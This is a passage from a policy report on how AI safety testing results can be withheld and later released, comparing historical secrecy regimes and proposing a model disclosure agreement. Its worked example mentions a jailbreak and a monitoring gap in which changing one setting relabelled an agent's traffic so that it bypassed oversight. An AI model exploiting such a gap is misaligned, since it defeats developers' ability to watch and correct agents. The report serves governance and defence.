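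OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and it is probably more access than most outside testers have had, but it is still less than an employee has.

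Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step. By 4 December it was complaining that its access was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's. These complaints are some evidence that the right to describe the terms of access is worth having, since the public learned of the problem before Apollo had published either report.

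### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

An assessor that offends a developer may not be given access again, and other developers may decide not to invite it. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI had also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response.

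METR's researchers stood by their substantive claims, and they had an argument for compromise, because without OpenAI's cooperation there would have been no independent report. METR also took no payment for the work, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis. But the researchers had to decide which redactions were important enough to mention, and a wish to be invited back could influence that kind of judgement without anyone intending it.

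A legal right of access would reduce this pressure. The European AI Office can read an unredacted Model Report even if the developer disliked its last assessment, and it could publish a statement on what the company left out of the public summary. The reported order to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments suggests that officials can face pressure too. A government that appointed an outside reviewer would therefore need to guarantee the reviewer's right to publish, as well as the right to read the unredacted report.

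## How the arrangements compare, and what a complete agreement would contain

Most arrangements for withholding sensitive data specify who may read it, but few set a date for making it public. The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" marks a fact that is not public or that nobody seems to have measured.

| Case | What was shared | Legal basis | Who can open it | Release trigger | Actual time to release | Known cost of the delay |
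|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Unpublished physics papers | None (consent) | Journal editor and authors | An editor's decision | About 5 years for the plutonium papers | Britain misjudged carbon; young authors waited for credit |
| ZETA fusion data, 1957 | Experimental results | Agreement between two governments | Both governments | An agreed month | About 5 months | A false claim may have stood up to 5 months longer |
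| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Nuclear weapons data | International agreement | The supplying government | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classified US records | Government information | Executive order | The agency, an appeals panel or the president | A set date; 25 years for historical records | Often 25 years; over 60 in one case | Unknown |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons and materials data | Statute | Energy Department, sometimes with others | None | Unknown | Slower release of other old files |
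| Secret patents | Patent applications | Statute | The agency that asked for secrecy | Yearly renewal decision | Unknown; under 1% of orders lifted a year, 2020–24 | Inventors' losses, total unknown |
| NSA cryptography review, 1981 | Research manuscripts | None (consent) | The author | The author's decision | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nuclear plant reports | Plant evaluations and fault warnings | Agreement; FOIA Exemption 4 | The operators' institute | None | No general release known | About 12 public safety notices dropped in two years |
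| Aviation reports | Voluntary safety data | Statute and federal rule | FAA | An uncorrected danger or another listed purpose | Unknown | Passengers cannot identify the airline |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Details too sensitive to publish | Voluntary pledge | The company | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| CAISI testing | Models, documents and test results | Unpublished agreements | Unknown | None public | Unknown for most of 40-plus evaluations | Unknown |
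| Section 3 framework, 2026 | The government's own testing rules | Executive order; FOIA exemptions | The White House or a court | None | Still withheld after 3 months | Small developers cannot tell whether it covers them |
| UK AISI testing | Models and safeguard details | Non-binding memoranda; any contracts unpublished | UK AISI; developers' role unknown | None | At least 2 weeks in one case | Unknown |
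| European Model Reports | Full risk reports | AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission | A successful request, or the archives after 30 years | Unknown | Unknown |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Statute | State officials, for other officials | None; yearly anonymised incident totals | First totals due January 2027 | Unknown |
| Project Zero | Software flaws | Google's policy | Google | A fixed date | Up to 90 days without a patch; usually 30 days after one | Users exposed meanwhile; harm unknown |
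| Anthropic's flaw reports | Software flaws | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | 90 days, with exceptions | Some overdue; average unknown | Users exposed meanwhile; harm unknown |
| GOLD EAGLE | Software flaws | Executive order; 2015 Act | Unknown | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flaws the US government keeps | Software flaws | White House policy | A board of agencies | Yearly reconsideration | Over 5 years in the Windows case | The WannaCry attack |
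| Redacted safety reports | Full reports, read by METR or Apollo | Agreement with the developer | The developer | None for the removed text | No release known | Readers have to trust the reviewer |

The harm from withholding material is unknown but may be large. The few recorded cases came to light because someone outside the arrangement later examined what had happened, as GAO did with the dropped nuclear notices. Most of the AI arrangements are less than three years old, and outsiders can't see enough of the withheld material to measure the harm.

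### The differences that affect release

Legal compulsion affects what a government receives, but it has done little to make that information public. The European AI Office gets an unredacted report by law, while UK AISI nearly lost its early access to two companies' models after one request from the White House. The European report can stay closed to the public for 30 years, and California's incident reports have no release date. Project Zero publishes within months, even though it has no legal power over software makers. A legislature that wants publication has to provide for it separately from the duty to report.

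When several parties share the release decision, publication is much harder to stall if any one of them can release the data than if all of them must agree. Under the 1958 defence agreement, Britain needs American consent to publish American data, so either country can block the other. Under Project Zero's policy, Google publishes on the due date even if the software maker objects. Leaving the decision to one person can also work, as when John Tate printed the plutonium papers in 1946, but nobody else had a duty to print them if he refused.

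The section 3 framework is the clearest case of secret rules, as opposed to secret data. The White House withheld the text. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not disclose when companies would start using the framework. In September, Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government was still refusing to release the text at the end of October.

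In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give people a reason to trust a model. He also asks whether a company would still be liable for a false safety claim that the government had accepted. He makes a strong case for publishing the definitions and criteria, but he slightly overstates the secrecy when he says nobody knows who the evaluators are, since the executive order gives the main decision to the NSA's director.

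### Have fixed dates led to more release?

Google's experience comes closest to a before-and-after test, because it reported flaws to software makers first without a deadline for patching them and then with one. Before the deadline, many patches took over six months. Under Project Zero's deadline, makers patched 97 per cent of flaws within 104 days. Google has not given a comparable percentage for the earlier period, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

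American declassification reviews carried out mostly because of the 25-year deadline released about 36.8 million pages in fiscal 2015. That was roughly a hundred times the 370,000 pages agencies released in fiscal 2014 when people asked for particular documents, because the deadline reviews didn't need a request for each document. Discretionary review looks better when measured by the share of pages released in full, which was 62 per cent for the requested documents and 42 per cent for the deadline reviews.

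The government rarely releases secret patents. It reviews them every year but has no deadline for releasing them. Some would have stayed secret under any rule because of their military uses, so it would be unfair to compare them directly with software flaws.

The evidence moderately favours fixed dates, because they require anyone who wants more secrecy to act to get it, instead of leaving people who want material released to request it when they often can't find out what to ask for. Fixed dates can also fail. Anthropic let some of its 90-day deadlines pass without publishing, and agencies can exempt records from the 25-year rule.

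A fixed publication date alone may be a poor fit for fast-moving AI research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts discussed a related question, when to update estimates of AI risk. They generally preferred to update after a real change, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on a schedule. A release rule can use both by setting a latest publication date and allowing earlier publication after an event such as a repair.

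### Proposals for tiered sharing

Tiered sharing gives different readers different amounts of the same information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest early version. Governments would receive details of how companies train and plan to use their models, along with risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks and safeguards. Developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. Companies could also tell some government agencies more than others, and reports to rivals could omit the company's name.

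The main objection is that the information is hard to sort. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and commercially valuable. In their cybersecurity example, rivals and outside experts would get complete reports of any theft of model weights. The reports would help rivals protect their own models, but would also reveal a good deal about the victim's defences. The proposal does not specify when reports would be made or provide for publishing them later.

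Jackson and colleagues apply tiers to risk models, which are structured estimates of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The 22 workshop participants supported sharing general conclusions widely but restricting detailed attack scenarios and numerical values to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted a reporting channel run by neither government nor industry, and legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has reduced it.

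The conclusions may depend on the hidden numbers. The workshop report warns that small changes in assumptions can produce very different results when data are poor. A member of the public who saw the structure of an estimate without its values could not tell whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. An independent reviewer could at least publish the range of results that plausible values would give.

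Testers who work inside a company need different rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them the same access as employees who do similar work. The public would get a detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions, and the company's board would be told about serious or unresolved concerns. Government would get a direct warning if the company's own procedures failed, which may be too late for an urgent danger. The quarterly deadline improves on most existing terms, but it does not cover the release of passages that the company redacts.

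The closest proposal to time-limited secrecy is Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which covers research claims and not the sharing of data with governments. It has four levels of disclosure:

- full publication;
- publication with redactions;
- access for vetted outsiders;
- delayed release, in which researchers announce immediately that something exists and why they are withholding it, then publish it once the risk falls or a remedy exists.

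A committee would have to describe who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. It would also set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. Its members would sign a public log, and anyone could challenge the restriction. A new committee would review the challenge, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

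These are good procedures, but the committee can still refuse release each time a date for reconsideration arrives. The lead researcher also sits on the first committee and may have an interest in the outcome. Navaie reduces that problem by requiring an independent member and a right of appeal, but does not set a final release date.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, limit what a company can claim while its evidence is secret. Evidence would be public by default, but a confidential panel or approved auditors would read anything too dangerous to release. If even they could not see the evidence, a paper could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model was safe enough to launch. A company could avoid this rule by announcing the claim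 on its own website. The same limit would work better in a contract with a government tester, because the contract could also cover the company's own announcements.

### An illustrative agreement

The following is an invented agreement between an AI developer, a government testing institute and an independent reviewer. Its time limits run from the day testing starts, so nobody can delay publication by finishing the report late.

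| Category of data | Who may read it before publication | Latest publication date |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, conclusions and the record of what was tested | The three parties | Launch day or day 180, whichever comes first |
| Flaws the developer can fix | The three parties and other companies at risk | 30 days after the fix or day 120, whichever comes first |
| Commercial details, such as computing power used in training | The three parties | 2 years |
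| Attack methods and test questions | Named testers, named developer staff and the reviewer | 3 years |
| The test version of the model | Named testers | Never |

The 180-day limit covers models that the developer never launches. The last row describes permanent secrecy, which the agreement states from the start.

The other terms are as follows.

1. **Permitted use.** The institute may use the data to test the model, warn people at risk and help repair flaws. No agency may use a flaw for spying or attack. The institute may tell a regulator about a false statement or a serious danger that the developer has left unrepaired.
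2. **Storage.** The model stays on the developer's systems, and the testers' access ends on day 60. The institute keeps the report and test logs on computers without an internet connection. The reviewer holds a second copy outside the developer's control.
3. **Onward sharing.** Another agency or an allied government may read only the categories that an annex lists for it, under the same terms. The developer has five working days to object to a new recipient, and the reviewer decides. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, the institute warns those companies within seven days of confirming it.
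4. **Breach.** Anyone who discovers a leak tells the other parties within 24 hours. The developer pays a deposit, which it loses if it hides or falsifies data. If the institute causes a leak, the government compensates the developer for proven losses up to a stated limit.
5. **Claims.** The developer may not cite unpublished results as evidence that its model is safe.
6. **Extensions.** A party that wants more time applies at least 30 days before the due date. The reviewer decides and publishes the reasons and the new date, leaving out only dangerous details. An extension lasts up to 60 days for a flaw and one year for an attack method. Embarrassment and staff shortages are not valid reasons.
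7. **The reviewer.** The developer and the government pay the reviewer's costs into a fund at the start. The reviewer cannot have worked for either in the previous two years. It may publish any category on its due date even if both object.
8. **Commitment.** On day 0 the institute publishes the agreement and a cryptographic commitment to its list of planned tests. When it finishes the report, it publishes a separate commitment for each part that might come out on its own.

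Some of these terms adapt existing proposals. The deposit is a version of the bond that Kolt and colleagues suggest, in which developers get their money back gradually if they take part in good faith. Charnock and colleagues recommend rules on copying, deleting and holding notes in escrow, and warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's view that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it.

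Clause 8 requires separate commitments because readers could not check one commitment covering the whole report until the whole report was public. The list of planned tests, fixed on day 0, lets readers look for omitted results. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related method, a cryptographically signed record of an organisation's code that auditors can inspect later.

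### One report from testing to full release

Suppose the developer submits an unreleased model called Heron. In the institute's tests, Heron takes over a simulated company network in four of ten attempts. The testers also find a jailbreak and a gap in the developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. The gap resembles one that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. In that case, according to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

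| Day | Date | What happens |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 1 February 2027 | Testing starts. The institute publishes the agreement and the commitment to its test list, without naming Heron. |
| 21 | 22 February | The institute finishes the report, publishes the remaining commitments and gives the reviewer a copy. |
| 28 | 1 March | The institute warns two other companies that the jailbreak works on their models. |
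| 43 | 16 March | The developer and both companies have blocked the jailbreak. |
| 60 | 2 April | The testers lose access to Heron. |
| 63 | 5 April | The developer launches Heron. The scores, the conclusions and the list of tests become public, with a notice that two flaws are still secret and when their details are due. |
| 73 | 15 April | The institute publishes the jailbreak. |
| 88 | 30 April | The developer asks for more time to close the monitoring gap. The reviewer allows 60 days and publishes the reasons. |
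| 140 | 21 June | The developer closes the gap. |
| 170 | 21 July | The institute publishes the details of the gap. |
| 731 | 1 February 2029 | The commercial details become public. |
| 1,096 | 1 February 2030 | The test questions and attack logs become public, except for three logs. |
| 1,461 | 1 February 2031 | The last three logs become public. |

The three logs show an attack on a factory controller. Many plants still use the controller, and its maker has not finished a patch, so the reviewer grants one extra year.

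Customers have Heron's scores on the first day they can buy it. Before then, the developer's staff might have used the model without outsiders knowing about its hacking skill, a drawback the agreement allows for up to 180 days. Details of the monitoring gap stay secret for over three months after launch, but readers know that the gap exists and when the details are due, so they can ask why the repair is taking so long.

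By 2031 the last logs will mostly interest historians and researchers who study how testing has changed. Readers can also use the logs to check whether the institute described the attacks accurately in 2027.

### Where the agreement could fail

A leak would do the most harm early. If a thief published the jailbreak on day 30, the developer would still have 13 days of work to do on the fix, and two other companies would also be exposed. Restricting access to named testers makes a leak less likely, but warning the other companies adds people who could leak the jailbreak. The institute should keep the random values behind its commitments separate from the report, so that a thief who stole only the report could not use the published codes to prove that it was genuine.

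If the developer went bankrupt in May 2027, it would lose the people who repair the model, and the monitoring gap might stay open while a buyer ran Heron on its own servers. The reviewer would still have funding and a copy of the report. An American bankruptcy trustee can often abandon a contract that both sides still have to perform, but the Supreme Court held in 2019 that this does not cancel rights already granted, so the reviewer's right to publish would probably survive. The buyer might still sue to stop publication of the commercial details it had paid for.

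A change of government or policy is harder to guard against. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* adds that a director hired that April was fired within days. Under the illustrative agreement, the reviewer could publish if the institute did not. But the institute's test results are government information, and officials could classify any that met the conditions in the executive order. The reviewer would then risk prosecution for publishing them. The public schedule would still show that a document was missing.

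A contract also can't override FOIA. A journalist could request the report before its publication date, and the institute would have to rely on an exemption to withhold it. A promise to publish in three years might make it harder to argue that the material is confidential today. A statute that set the same dates and protected the data until then would remove most of this uncertainty, although a later legislature could change the statute.

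The agreement works least well for a capability that stays dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that early warning helps defenders only while potential attackers are unaware of a capability or can't get a model that has it. Once anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Heron, hiding Heron's scores achieves little. But a working method for making a virus could still be dangerous after every AI company knew that models could produce such a method. If the reviewer extended the method's secrecy every year, the three-year date would have very little effect.

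After a second extension, the agreement could send such material to a new panel, at least half of whose members had not worked on the case, as in Navaie's appeals procedure. The panel could decide to keep the method secret permanently and publish its reasons, while the scores and the developer's response stayed public. If the model had produced a nuclear weapon design, the parties would not have this choice, because that part of the report would be Restricted Data, which only the Energy Department can declassify. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that people who obtained nuclear secrets by prompting a model could face criminal penalties.
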